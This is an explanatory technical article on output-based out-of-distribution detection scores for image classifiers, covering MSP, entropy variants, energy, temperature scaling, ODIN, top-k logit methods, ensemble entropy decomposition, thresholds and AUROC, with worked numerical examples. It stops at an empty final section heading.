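# Output-based out-of-distribution scores and what they leave out of a network's internal representations

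## What a classifier computes and what counts as out-of-distribution

An image classifier assigns each picture one label from a fixed list. Training adjusts its parameters until its labels mostly match those people gave to a large set of example pictures, and a test on new pictures from the same source then measures its accuracy. After deployment, the source changes. Users upload selfies to a food classifier, or a car's camera picks up an object that was absent from the training data. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), gives both as cases in which the system should reject the input or hand over to a person. An ordinary classifier can do neither because its list has no entry for "none of these", so it labels the selfie as some kind of food. Out-of-distribution detection tries to identify such inputs. The approach that needs the least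 computation reduces the classifier's existing output to one number and treats an unusual value as a warning.

### From pixels to probabilities

CIFAR-10, a standard research dataset, serves as an example. It contains 60,000 colour photographs of 32 × 32 pixels, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each photograph belongs to one of ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship or truck. Researchers often classify them with ResNet-18, a convolutional network with eighteen layers. Each pixel has three colour values, so the network's input for each photograph is 3,072 numbers.

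Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, split such a model into an encoder, a classification layer and a softmax step. The *encoder* is everything up to the layer before last. It turns the photograph into a vector $z$ of 512 activations, called *features*. Training, rather than a designer, determines what each feature represents, mainly by adjusting the features to help tell the ten classes apart.

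The *classification layer* turns the features into ten *logits*, one per class:

$$\ell_k = w_k \cdot z + b_k, \qquad k = 1, \dots, 10$$

Each class has its own 512 weights $w_k$ and a constant $b_k$, so a logit is just a weighted sum of the features, shifted by a constant. Logits have no fixed scale and can be negative. *Softmax* converts them into probabilities by taking exponentials and dividing by their total:

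$$p_k = \frac{e^{\ell_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{10} e^{\ell_j}}$$

Suppose a photograph produces a logit of 4 for cat, 3 for dog and 0 for each of the other eight classes. The exponentials are 54.6, 20.1 and eight ones, which add up to 82.7. Softmax then gives cat a probability of 0.66, dog 0.24 and every other class about 0.012, so the classifier labels the photograph cat.

An *output-based score* is computed only from the logits or the softmax probabilities. The best known are the maximum softmax probability (0.66 in the example), the predictive entropy, which is high when the probability is spread evenly over the classes, and the energy score, which combines all the logits into one number. A *feature-based score* is computed from the 512 features, one step before the logits, and typically measures how far they are from the features of the training photographs.

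### In-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs

An input is *in-distribution* (ID) if it comes from the same distribution as the training data, and *out-of-distribution* (OOD) otherwise. For the CIFAR-10 network, the 10,000 test photographs are ID and a picture of an apple or a mountain is OOD.

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, offers a stricter definition. A distribution counts as OOD if, for any share of its probability below 100%, some region holds more than that share and practically none of the ID data. Photographs of cars meet this definition when the ID data is a dataset of labelled animals, but many other pairs of distributions do not. Li and colleagues use a toy case in which ID values follow a bell curve centred on 0 and OOD values follow an equally wide one centred on 2. A value of 1 is equally likely under both, so no score could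 determine which curve it came from. Strictly, whether an input is OOD depends on its source, which may not be identifiable from the input itself.

Distributions can differ in more than one way. Under *covariate shift* the inputs change but the set of correct labels stays the same, as when the photographs are blurred or the camera is working at night. Under *semantic shift* the inputs belong to classes that the model never learned. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) gives the conditions formally. Covariate shift means

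$$P_{\text{train}}(x) \neq P_{\text{test}}(x), \qquad P_{\text{train}}(y \mid x) = P_{\text{test}}(y \mid x),$$

where $x$ is the image and $y$ its label, while semantic shift means that the training labels and the test labels have no member in common.

*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats semantic shift (for example, a bicycle that the system has no category for) and covariate shift (for example, a night-time street full of familiar objects) as separate axes. Real data usually mixes the two, as in an image of that bicycle at night. Even in principle, as Yang and colleagues note, a change in the labels also changes the inputs, because bicycles do not look like trucks. "Pure" semantic shift can therefore only mean that the class changes while properties such as lighting and style stay the same. ImageNet-OOD is an attempt to approximate this.

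The distinction matters because the classifier should respond differently in each case. No label on the list is correct for a new class, so the classifier should decline to give one. A blurred photograph of a dog still shows a dog, and Zhang and colleagues want the classifier to label it as one. They even count the photograph as ID, because its label is still on the list. Li and colleagues count it as OOD through covariate shift, which has the advantage of separating where an input came from and how the classifier should handle it.

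Yang and colleagues describe semantic shift as the mainstream target of OOD detection, with exceptions for settings such as medical imaging, where a cautious system might refuse any input that departs from its training data. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, instead say that detection methods typically operate under label-preserving shift. That claim is hard to reconcile with the survey by Yang and colleagues or with how the OpenOOD benchmark works.

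Benchmarks sort their OOD datasets into *near* and *far*. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, Zhang and colleagues put CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet in the near group, which both consist of photographs of particular objects, such as bottles and apples. The far group contains handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN), surface patterns (Textures) and scenes (Places365). *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), for example, still uses this grouping.

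*OpenOOD* (2022), the benchmark's first version, says that the near datasets differ from the ID data only in their classes, while the far datasets also have an obvious covariate shift. A detector might therefore do well on MNIST because the images are grey and flat, even if it is completely insensitive to new classes of object. Semantic closeness is hard to define for ImageNet's thousand very varied classes, so Zhang and colleagues grouped the OOD datasets by how well existing detectors performed on them, which makes near-OOD harder than far-OOD on ImageNet by construction.

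### Label uncertainty

Softmax assigns probabilities that sum to one across the known classes, leaving none for "something else". Li and colleagues call doubt about which known class an input belongs to *label uncertainty*, and they distinguish it from doubt about whether the input is OOD.

Suppose a classifier trained to distinguish cats from dogs is given a photograph of an airplane. Its encoder learned only features that separate cats from dogs, such as ear shape and muzzle length. If the airplane's outline happens to produce features far on the cat side of the boundary, the cat logit will be well above the dog logit, and softmax will give cat a probability of 0.99. Label uncertainty is then close to zero even though the input is OOD. Label uncertainty can also be nearly as high as possible for an ID input. If a photograph from the classifier's own test set shows a cat curled up against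 a dog, the two logits may be about equal, giving each label a probability of about half.

Both mismatches occur in ordinary data. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes. Li and colleagues identified these photographs using human annotations and found that the networks were much more uncertain on them than on ID images generally. Output-based scores separated these photographs from the new classes in ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. AUROC is the probability that a score ranks a random ID input and a random OOD input in the right order, so 0.5 is chance. The opposite mismatch occurred with pictures of striped patterns from the Textures dataset. The networks' uncertainties on these pictures looked just like those on ID photographs, and every score tested on them performed at about chance.

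Output-based scores can still be useful. An unfamiliar object often produces logits that don't clearly favor one class, and Li and colleagues, who are among the strongest critics of these methods, still call the maximum softmax probability highly competitive on current benchmarks. Label uncertainty is a proxy for being OOD, and how good a proxy it is depends on which classes the network learned and which inputs it later receives.

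### Three jobs for one family of scores

Researchers use this small family of scores for three different jobs, and papers do not always keep them apart.

The most familiar use of an OOD score is to flag a single input. The detector computes a score for one photograph, compares it with a threshold and either passes or flags the photograph. If the threshold on the maximum softmax probability is 0.6, the photograph with 0.66 for cat passes, and one whose top class gets 0.41 is flagged. A good detector passes most ID inputs and flags most OOD ones.

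A score can also be used to judge how well a classifier performs on an unlabelled batch, such as ten thousand new images at a hospital or company. *ALSA* (2025) estimates the accuracy itself, and its tests cover re-collected versions of standard datasets, artificial corruptions and data that drift over time. *Suitability Filter* (2025) tests only whether accuracy on the new data has fallen below its level on a labelled test set, and does not accept or reject individual inputs. A score can be wrong about many individual images and still work well for this purpose if the errors roughly cancel. The shift is usually covariate, since accuracy is only worth estimating when the correct answer is one of the classifier's classes.

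The remaining task is to forecast, from ID data alone, how well a model will transfer to new classes. This task compares whole networks instead of scoring new inputs. Chou and colleagues define a *marker* as a single number computed from a model and its ID data, such as the average entropy of the CIFAR-10 network over its own test photographs. The marker is meant to predict the accuracy of a *linear probe*. To obtain that accuracy, researchers freeze the encoder, replace the classification layer with a new linear classifier, train it on the frozen features with labelled data from other classes (such as those of CIFAR-100), and measure how often it is right. A marker succeeds if networks with better marker values have more accurate probes.

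A network that does well at one of these jobs may do badly at another, and sometimes improving one worsens the other. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, studied neural collapse, the tendency of long training to shrink each class's features towards a single point. Collapse leaves empty space around each cluster, which makes unfamiliar inputs easier to detect, but it also removes variation within a class that a new task might have used. They built networks with one feature layer that encourages collapse and one that resists it. In their version of VGG17, an older convolutional design, at a threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs, detection from the collapsed layer also accepted 65% of OOD inputs, against 88% for the uncollapsed layer. But linear probes had a 66% error on new classes with the collapsed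 features and 42% with the uncollapsed ones. The two layers were designed to differ in the same network, so the size of these gaps is weak evidence about ordinary models. The collapsed layer was also better at detection and worse at transfer in a ResNet-18 and a small vision transformer.

Accuracy on the original task does not reliably predict detection performance either. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) ran 21 detection methods on 56 ImageNet models that share one architecture but were trained differently. Detection improved with in-distribution accuracy at first, then got worse once advanced training recipes pushed accuracy past the baseline. A model that detects out-of-distribution inputs well may also classify poorly under covariate shift. In *The Best of Both Worlds*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024) found that the classification accuracy of models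 with state-of-the-art detection could fall dramatically under even minor noise.

Chou and colleagues suggest that output-based scores predict transfer poorly because they "discard too much of the rich information in internal representations", information that the geometry of the features keeps. This claim needs testing. Chou and colleagues include AUROC among those scores, but AUROC measures how well a score separates two sets of inputs and does not score individual inputs.

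## How the output-based scores are computed

An output-based score reduces a vector of logits to one number, so many different vectors get the same score. If familiar and unfamiliar pictures differ only in ways that don't affect the score, no threshold can separate them. It therefore helps to know which differences between logit vectors change each score.

In the formulas below, $K$ is the number of classes, $\ell_{\max}$ is the largest logit and $\log$ is the natural logarithm, so entropies are in nats. Some papers report a score that is high for ID inputs and others report its negative, but detection depends only on how the score orders the inputs.

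### Maximum softmax probability

The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the probability of the top class:

$$\text{MSP} = \max_k p_k = \frac{1}{\sum_{j} e^{-(\ell_{\max} - \ell_j)}}$$

The second form comes from dividing the numerator and denominator of softmax by $e^{\ell_{\max}}$. It depends only on the gaps between the top logit and the others. A logit that is 2 below the top adds 0.135 to the denominator, while one that is 8 below adds 0.0003. In practice, MSP therefore mostly measures how close the next-highest logits are to the top one.

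Maximum softmax probability (MSP) was used as a confidence measure before deep learning. *Which Models Are Innately Best at Uncertainty Estimation?* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2022) cites work from 1995. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) made it the standard baseline for OOD detection. Its experiments showed that the value of MSP is a poor guide to how sure anyone should be, but that the order in which it ranks inputs can still be useful. A classifier of handwritten digits had an average confidence of 91% on random noise, yet MSP ranked a real digit above a noise image about 90% of the time. A CIFAR-10 classifier had an average confidence of 72% on photographs of scenes, with an AUROC of 95%.

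### Entropy and its generalisations

Predictive entropy uses all the probabilities:

$$H(p) = -\sum_{k} p_k \log p_k$$

It is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\log K$, when every class has an equal share. Entropy can therefore separate outputs that MSP cannot. Take the probabilities (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). Both have an MSP of 0.6, but their entropies are 0.67 and 0.95, because the second spreads the remaining 0.4 over two classes. (Softmax never produces an exact zero, though it can come very close.)

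How much entropy can add to MSP depends on how confident the network is. With $K$ classes and a top probability $m$ above one half, entropy must lie between $h(m)$ and $h(m) + (1-m)\log(K-1)$, where $h(m) = -m\log m - (1-m)\log(1-m)$. It is lowest when all the remaining probability is on one other class and highest when that probability is spread evenly over the other classes. With ten classes and $m = 0.6$, entropy can range from 0.67 to 1.55. With $m = 0.99$, it can range only from 0.056 to 0.078, so it adds little to MSP when the prediction is confident.

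The measurements fit this. *Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) found that entropy did not significantly beat MSP on ordinary overconfident networks, but helped much more after training with a loss that keeps the probabilities spread out. In *Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026), CIFAR-10 networks trained with the usual loss and tested with house numbers as the OOD images had an AUROC of 88.4% with entropy and 88.2% with MSP. That gap is much smaller than the standard deviation between training runs, which was over three points. The two scores can disagree more on ImageNet because it has a thousand classes. Liu, Lochman and Zach (2023) found in *GEN* that entropy beat MSP by 0.8 to 2.6 points on six ImageNet classifiers.

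Rényi entropy adds a parameter $\alpha$ that controls how much the small probabilities count:

$$H_\alpha(p) = \frac{1}{1-\alpha} \log \sum_k p_k^{\alpha}$$

As $\alpha$ approaches 1, this becomes the Shannon entropy above. At $\alpha = 2$ it is the *collision entropy*, minus the logarithm of the probability that two labels drawn independently from $p$ are the same. As $\alpha$ goes to infinity, only the largest probability matters and the formula becomes $-\log \text{MSP}$, so MSP is an extreme member of the entropy family. The entropies of the two outputs with a top probability of 0.6 differ by 0.34 at $\alpha = 0.5$, 0.28 at $\alpha = 1$, 0.17 at $\alpha = 2$ and 0 in the infinite limit. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) defines Rényi and collision entropy among the scores for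 its benchmark.

Liu, Lochman and Zach wanted to see how far a detector could get with nothing but the softmax output, since the owners of commercial networks often keep the features and training data private. They also cite neural collapse as a reason to expect that the features contain little the logits lack, which is close to the opposite of what Chou and colleagues claim. Their *generalised entropy* is

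$$G_\gamma(p) = \sum_{k \in \text{top } M} p_k^{\gamma}(1-p_k)^{\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = 0.1,$$

where the sum covers only the $M$ most probable classes, 100 out of ImageNet's 1,000. The small exponent makes the score extremely sensitive to slight departures from certainty. A class with a probability of one in a thousand contributes 0.50 to the sum and a class with one in a million contributes 0.25, only half as much. In Shannon entropy the first contribution is 500 times the second. The same sensitivity explains the cut-off at $M$, because without it hundreds of classes with minute, essentially random probabilities would swamp the rest. Averaged over six classifiers and four OOD datasets, generalised entropy had an AUROC of 85.7%, compared with 83.1% for Shannon entropy and 81.6% for MSP.

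### What softmax removes

Every score so far is a function of the softmax probabilities, so none can register a difference that softmax has already removed. Softmax removes exactly one thing. If every logit rises by the same constant $c$, then

$$\frac{e^{\ell_k + c}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j + c}} = \frac{e^c\, e^{\ell_k}}{e^c \sum_j e^{\ell_j}} = p_k,$$

because the factor $e^c$ cancels. The probabilities preserve all the gaps between logits and lose their common level.

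The logits (10, 5, 5) and (5, 0, 0) differ only by a constant, so they give the same probabilities, with 0.987 for the top class and an entropy of 0.080 nats. Any score computed from the probabilities is therefore the same for both. The constant doesn't affect which label is chosen, but it may help a detector, because networks tend to give familiar pictures a larger top logit. Two simple scores keep this information.

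### Maximum logit and energy

The *maximum logit* score is $\ell_{\max}$ itself. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) proposed it in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* after finding that MSP did poorly with large numbers of classes. ImageNet has many classes that look alike, such as breeds of dog. A clear photograph of one breed can produce high logits for several, and softmax then divides the probability among them, so the photograph gets a low MSP even though it is in-distribution. The maximum logit avoids this problem because it does not fall when a similar class also gets a high logit.

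Replacing MSP with the maximum logit barely changed the average AUROC on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are fairly distinct (90.1% to 90.2%). On Places365, which has 365 kinds of scene, the average rose from 76.0% to 85.8%. The ImageNet gain was smaller, from 85.2% to 87.2%, and on one type of random noise the maximum logit was ten points worse. Another clear limitation is that the maximum logit ignores every logit except the top one.

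The *energy* score uses all of them. It takes the logarithm of the softmax denominator, a quantity known as the log-sum-exp (LSE):

$$\text{LSE} = \log \sum_k e^{\ell_k}, \qquad E = -\text{LSE}$$

Low energy is meant to indicate an ID input. The log-sum-exp lies between $\ell_{\max}$ and $\ell_{\max} + \log K$, so it behaves like a softened maximum. Adding a constant to every logit shifts the log-sum-exp by that constant but doesn't change the softmax. For example, the log-sum-exp is 10.01 for the logits (10, 5, 5) and 5.01 for (5, 0, 0).

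The name comes from a way of reading a classifier as a model of the images themselves. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, treated $e^{\ell_k}$ as proportional to the joint probability density of an image and the label $k$. Summing over the labels gives the density of the image alone:

$$p(x) = \frac{\sum_k e^{\ell_k(x)}}{Z}$$

Here $Z$ is an unknown constant, the same for every image, so the log-sum-exp would rank images by probability. In *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) then applied the score to ordinary classifiers without retraining them, and wrote that energy is "provably aligned with the density of inputs".

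That claim is too strong for an ordinary classifier. The usual training loss is $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the correct label, and it depends only on the softmax probabilities. Adding the same constant to all of an image's logits, with a different constant for each training image, would change the supposed densities arbitrarily without changing the loss. The gradient of the loss with respect to the logits is $p_k - 1$ for the correct class and $p_k$ for each other class, and these sum to zero. Training pushes the correct logit up and the others down. Once the correct class leads, this raises the log-sum-exp, but nothing in the loss directly favors higher logits overall for more common images. If common images do get higher logits overall, that is a by-product of how the network shares its weights between inputs.

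There is also some evidence that energy doesn't succeed by estimating density. Grathwohl and colleagues added a term to the loss to make their network learn a density. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data and house numbers as the OOD data, that network's log-density had an AUROC of 0.67, while its MSP had 0.89. Liu and colleagues got 0.91 from the energy of a classifier that was not trained to model density. If energy worked by estimating density, the first network should have had the advantage, although the two networks also differ in other ways.

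### How MSP and energy are related

Taking the logarithm of MSP gives an exact connection between these scores:

$$\log \text{MSP} = \log \frac{e^{\ell_{\max}}}{\sum_k e^{\ell_k}} = \ell_{\max} - \text{LSE} = \ell_{\max} + E$$

Liu and colleagues use this identity to explain MSP's weakness. Familiar images tend to have both a larger top logit and a larger log-sum-exp. The log of MSP is the first minus the second, so the subtraction cancels much of the useful signal.

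*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* compares two images given to a CIFAR-10 classifier, one from CIFAR-10 and the other of a house number. Their maximum softmax probabilities (MSPs) were almost the same, 1.0 and 0.99, but their energies were −11.19 and −7.11. The log of the MSP equals the energy plus the maximum logit, and $\log 0.99$ is only about −0.01, so the maximum logits were about 11.2 and 7.1. Nearly all of the difference in energy therefore came from the maximum logit, as it must whenever both MSPs are close to 1.

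The results for the full datasets were less clear than for the single pair of images. Across six OOD datasets, switching from MSP to energy cut the share of OOD images accepted from 51% to 33%, at a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images. Average AUROC rose by only one point, from 90.9% to 91.9%. It fell from 91.9% to 91.0% on the house-number dataset used in the example, and by over three points on Textures.

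Energy has blind spots of its own. The following logit vectors show how the four simplest scores can agree and disagree:

| Logits | MSP | Entropy | Maximum logit | Log-sum-exp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 5, 5) | 0.987 | 0.080 | 10 | 10.01 |
| (5, 0, 0) | 0.987 | 0.080 | 5 | 5.01 |
| (9.32, 9.32, 0) | 0.500 | 0.694 | 9.32 | 10.01 |
| (10, 9, 9) | 0.576 | 0.975 | 10 | 10.55 |

The logit vectors (10, 5, 5) and (9.32, 9.32, 0) have nearly the same energy, although the first gives an almost certain prediction and the second a tie between two classes. Moving from (10, 5, 5) to (10, 9, 9) leaves the maximum logit unchanged but lowers MSP and raises the log-sum-exp, so the input looks less familiar by MSP and more familiar by energy. A change in the features that leaves every logit unchanged also leaves all four scores unchanged.

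### Temperature scaling and ODIN

Dividing all the logits by a number $T$, called the *temperature*, before applying softmax changes how much the distant classes count:

$$p_k(T) = \frac{e^{\ell_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 makes the class probabilities more even. It never changes which class is most probable for a given image, but it can change which of two images has the higher MSP.

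Suppose a classifier has three classes: dog, cat and truck. One image has logits (6, 5, 0) and another has (6, 4, 4). At $T = 1$ their MSPs are 0.73 and 0.79, so the second looks more familiar, because the first image's top two logits are closer together. At $T = 1000$ the MSPs are 0.3341 and 0.3338, so the first looks more familiar.

Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, explain the reversal with a Taylor expansion. Write $U_1$ for the average gap between the top logit and the others, and $U_2$ for the average squared gap. When $T$ is large, the top probability is close to $1/K$, and its small remaining variation follows

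$$\frac{1}{T}\left(U_1 - \frac{U_2}{2T}\right).$$

As $T$ grows, the second term vanishes and the score ranks images by $U_1$ alone. The average gap is 3.5 for (6, 5, 0) and 2 for (6, 4, 4). A high temperature therefore makes the score measure how far the top logit is above the rest on average, rather than how close the nearest rival is. This can be the better measure for real photographs. Liang and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 dog whose cat logit is close behind the dog logit, while the vehicle logits are far below. They also show an unfamiliar image with one large logit and the others bunched together.

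At a large temperature, the softmax score becomes a simple function of the gaps between logits. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes this as transforming the score "back to the logit space". That is only partly right, because adding a constant to every logit still leaves the score unchanged. For example, the logits (10, 5, 5) and (5, 0, 0) have the same MSP at every temperature.

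ODIN, a detector by Liang and colleagues, combines a high temperature (often 1,000) with a small change to the input. It computes how each pixel affects the top probability, shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises that probability, and runs the network again. The shift tends to raise the score of ID images more than that of OOD images. Because this step needs gradients through the whole network, ODIN uses more than the outputs. In the best-known comparison, which uses cropped Tiny ImageNet pictures as the OOD data, the two steps together cut the share of accepted OOD images from 34.7% to 4.3% for a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, and from 38.9% to 23.4% for a Wide ResNet. Liang and colleagues chose the temperature and the size of the shift using 1,000 images from each OOD dataset, which a deployed system would not normally have, although they report that the choice of tuning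 dataset mattered little.

Engineers also use temperature scaling for *calibration*, adjusting a network's probabilities until they match how often it is right. Calibration uses much milder temperatures than ODIN, but it can also change the ranking of inputs. The main text of *GEN* (2023) says that calibration by monotone transformations of the logits should not affect the AUROC of MSP, but results in its supplement contradict this. For Swin, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, MSP's average AUROC was 78.0% at $T = 0.2$, 87.6% at $T = 1$ and 88.5% at $T = 2$. The AUROC of maximum logit stayed the same, because dividing every logit by the same number preserves the order of inputs by their top logit.

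The best temperature also depends on the task. Galil and colleagues tested 484 ImageNet models on ID images and found that calibration usually improved how well MSP ranked correct predictions above wrong ones. The models that benefited tended to have temperatures below 1, whereas ODIN uses a temperature above 1.

Energy has a temperature version as well:

$$E(T) = -T \log \sum_k e^{\ell_k/T}$$

As $T$ approaches zero, $-E(T)$ becomes the maximum logit. When $T$ is very large, $-E(T)$ is approximately $T\log K$ plus the *average* logit, so it ranks images by that average. Liu and colleagues found that high temperatures made energy worse at separating ID from OOD images, and recommended using $T = 1$. The average logit seems to be a poor signal. When Hendrycks and colleagues tried it on networks trained to recognise several objects per image, its AUROC was 48% on one dataset and 56% on another,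 compared with over 90% for the maximum logit on both.

### Which way the lower logits should count

MSP and energy treat the lower logits in opposite ways, and the maximum logit leaves them out. Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration*, write the three scores as one family to make this explicit. Raising a lower logit increases the log-sum-exp and decreases $\log \text{MSP}$, so its effect has a positive sign in one and a negative sign in the other. They then asked which sign works best, and found that it varied from one ImageNet network to another. These are the percentages of OOD images accepted at a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, so lower is better:

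| Score | ResNet-50d | MobileNetV3 | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 77.8 | 75.0 | 54.2 |
| Maximum logit | 80.3 | 66.4 | 47.9 |
| Energy | 86.1 | 64.3 | 48.7 |

Each score is the best of the three on one network. Energy is the worst choice for ResNet-50d and the best for MobileNetV3.

Their method, ATLI, picks the logits and signs separately for each network. It sorts every image's logits from largest to smallest and standardises each rank using the training data, so that the second-largest logit, for instance, has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Writing $\tilde\ell_{(i)}$ for the standardised logit of rank $i$, the score is

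$$\tilde\ell_{(1)} + \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M} s_i\, \tilde\ell_{(i)},$$

where $M$ is a set of chosen ranks and each sign $s_i$ is +1 or −1. To choose them without real OOD data, Shijo and colleagues made artificial examples. Half were even blends of two training images from different classes, and half were feature vectors sampled from the outskirts of the training features. They kept the tenth of the ranks that best separated these examples from the training images, and gave each a sign according to which group had the higher average.

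In one large transformer, the 190th and 900th largest logits separated ID from OOD images about as well as the largest, while the second and the 350th hardly separated them. Averaged over six networks, ATLI accepted 47.8% of OOD images, compared with 54.5% for the maximum logit. On MobileNetV3, however, ATLI's own choice of ranks did worse than a fixed range of ranks 10 to 80, accepting 65.4% of OOD images instead of 60.8%. That comparison favours the fixed range because Shijo and colleagues picked it after seeing which ranks separated real OOD images well on most of their networks.

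Shijo and colleagues tested one trained version of each architecture, so their results cannot separate the effects of architecture and training recipe. Krumpl and colleagues had already found large differences between networks that share an architecture. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier varied both architecture and training recipe, and report that which scores are competitive varies with the geometry of the learned features. So a ranking of output-based scores on one network is weak evidence of their ranking on another, even though every formula is fixed and simple.

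### Splitting the entropy of an ensemble

All these formulas apply to a single network. With an *ensemble*, several networks trained separately on the same task, it is possible to split predictive entropy into two parts. Let $p^{(n)}$ be the probabilities from network $n$ out of $N$, and let $\bar p$ be their average. Then

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n} H\big(p^{(n)}\big)}_{\text{expected entropy}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}\sum_k p_k^{(n)} \log \frac{p_k^{(n)}}{\bar p_k}}_{\text{mutual information}}$$

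Splitting the logarithm in the last term into $\log p_k^{(n)} - \log \bar p_k$ verifies the identity, because the first part averages to minus the expected entropy and the second to $H(\bar p)$. Expected entropy measures how unsure the networks are individually, while mutual information measures how much they disagree and is zero only when they all give the same probabilities.

Suppose two networks each classify an image as cat or dog. If both output (0.5, 0.5), the total entropy is 0.69, all of it expected entropy. This is the natural result for a photograph of a cat and a dog together. If one network outputs (0.99, 0.01) and the other (0.01, 0.99), the average is again (0.5, 0.5) and the total entropy is still 0.69, but the expected entropy is only 0.06 and the mutual information is 0.64. Each network assigns high probability to a different class, which might happen when an unfamiliar object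 falls in a region where the training data didn't determine the output.

The split can therefore separate some cases of label uncertainty from unfamiliarity, which the entropy of a single network cannot do. Whether this improves detection in practice has to be tested. It cannot help when the networks all confidently make the same mistake. If they all give an airplane a 0.99 probability of being a cat, both the expected entropy and the mutual information are close to zero.

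## Flagging single inputs with thresholds and AUROC

A detector flags inputs by comparing their scores with a threshold, which is usually chosen without OOD data. Scores such as MSP are meant to be high for familiar inputs. An engineer computes the score for held-out ID images, which the network did not train on, and sets the threshold so that a chosen share of them score above it. With 1,000 held-out images and a target of 95%, the threshold goes just above the 50th lowest score. The detector then accepts new inputs that score above the threshold and flags the rest. Using training images would usually set the threshold too high, because networks tend to be more confident on them.

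This procedure keeps false alarms at about 5% of ID inputs, with a sampling error of about 0.7 points for 1,000 images. It does not control how many OOD inputs the detector catches, and the 5% applies only while new ID inputs resemble the held-out ones. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, used CIFAR-100 to test a related procedure that picks a threshold on validation data to keep the error rate among accepted images below a set limit. The error rate stayed below the limit on ordinary test images but began to exceed it when they corrupted the images.

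Adding OOD examples to the held-out data helps only if future OOD inputs resemble them. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) chose an MSP threshold of 0.952 for a CIFAR-100 network, using CIFAR-10 images as the OOD examples. On a test with handwritten digits as the OOD data, the best threshold was 0.766. Their measure, F1, combines the share of accepted images that are ID and correctly labelled with the share of all ID images that the system accepts and labels correctly. F1 was 24.4% at the 0.952 threshold and 27.2% at the best one. F1 also depends on how many OOD images the test contains, so part of the change in the best threshold may come from a different mix of images.

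### The ROC curve and AUROC

Researchers who compare scores want a measure that does not depend on a single threshold. The *receiver operating characteristic* (ROC) curve plots the share of ID inputs accepted against the share of OOD inputs accepted at every possible threshold.

Suppose four ID images have confidences of 0.95, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and three OOD images have 0.85, 0.5 and 0.4. Lowering the threshold past one image at a time gives these points:

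| Threshold just below | ID accepted | OOD accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2/4 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 2/4 | 1/3 |
| 0.8 | 3/4 | 1/3 |
| 0.6 | 4/4 | 1/3 |
| 0.5 | 4/4 | 2/3 |
| 0.4 | 4/4 | 3/3 |

With the OOD share on the horizontal axis, the area under the curve consists of three strips, each one third wide, with heights of 1/2, 1 and 1. Their areas add up to 5/6, or about 0.83, which is the AUROC.

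Counting pairs gives the same answer. There are 4 × 3 = 12 ways to pair an ID image with an OOD image. The OOD image at 0.85 scores below two of the ID images, and the other two OOD images score below all four, so 2 + 4 + 4 = 10 of the 12 pairs are in the right order. The two methods agree because each strip belongs to one OOD image, and its height is the share of ID images that score above it. In general, for $n$ ID scores $s_i$ and $m$ OOD scores $t_j$,

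$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left(\mathbb{1}[s_i > t_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{1}[s_i = t_j]\right),$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, so a tie counts as half a correct pair.

This formula depends only on the order of the scores. If $f$ is strictly increasing, then $f(s_i) > f(t_j)$ exactly when $s_i > t_j$, so applying $f$ to every score leaves the AUROC unchanged. MSP and its logarithm therefore have the same AUROC, although a threshold of 0.6 on MSP becomes −0.51 on its logarithm. Temperature scaling can change the AUROC of MSP because it can change the order of the images' scores.

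Rounding can also change the AUROC, because it turns different scores into ties. Jaeger and colleagues found that very confident networks often produce probabilities that round to exactly 1. For a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, the AUROC of MSP for separating correct from incorrect predictions was 94.9% with 64-bit numbers, 85.9% with the usual 32-bit numbers and 69.3% with 16-bit numbers. Some reported weaknesses of MSP may therefore come from rounding. Jaeger and colleagues recommend computing the softmax in 64-bit precision or applying a temperature before the softmax.

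### What a good AUROC leaves open

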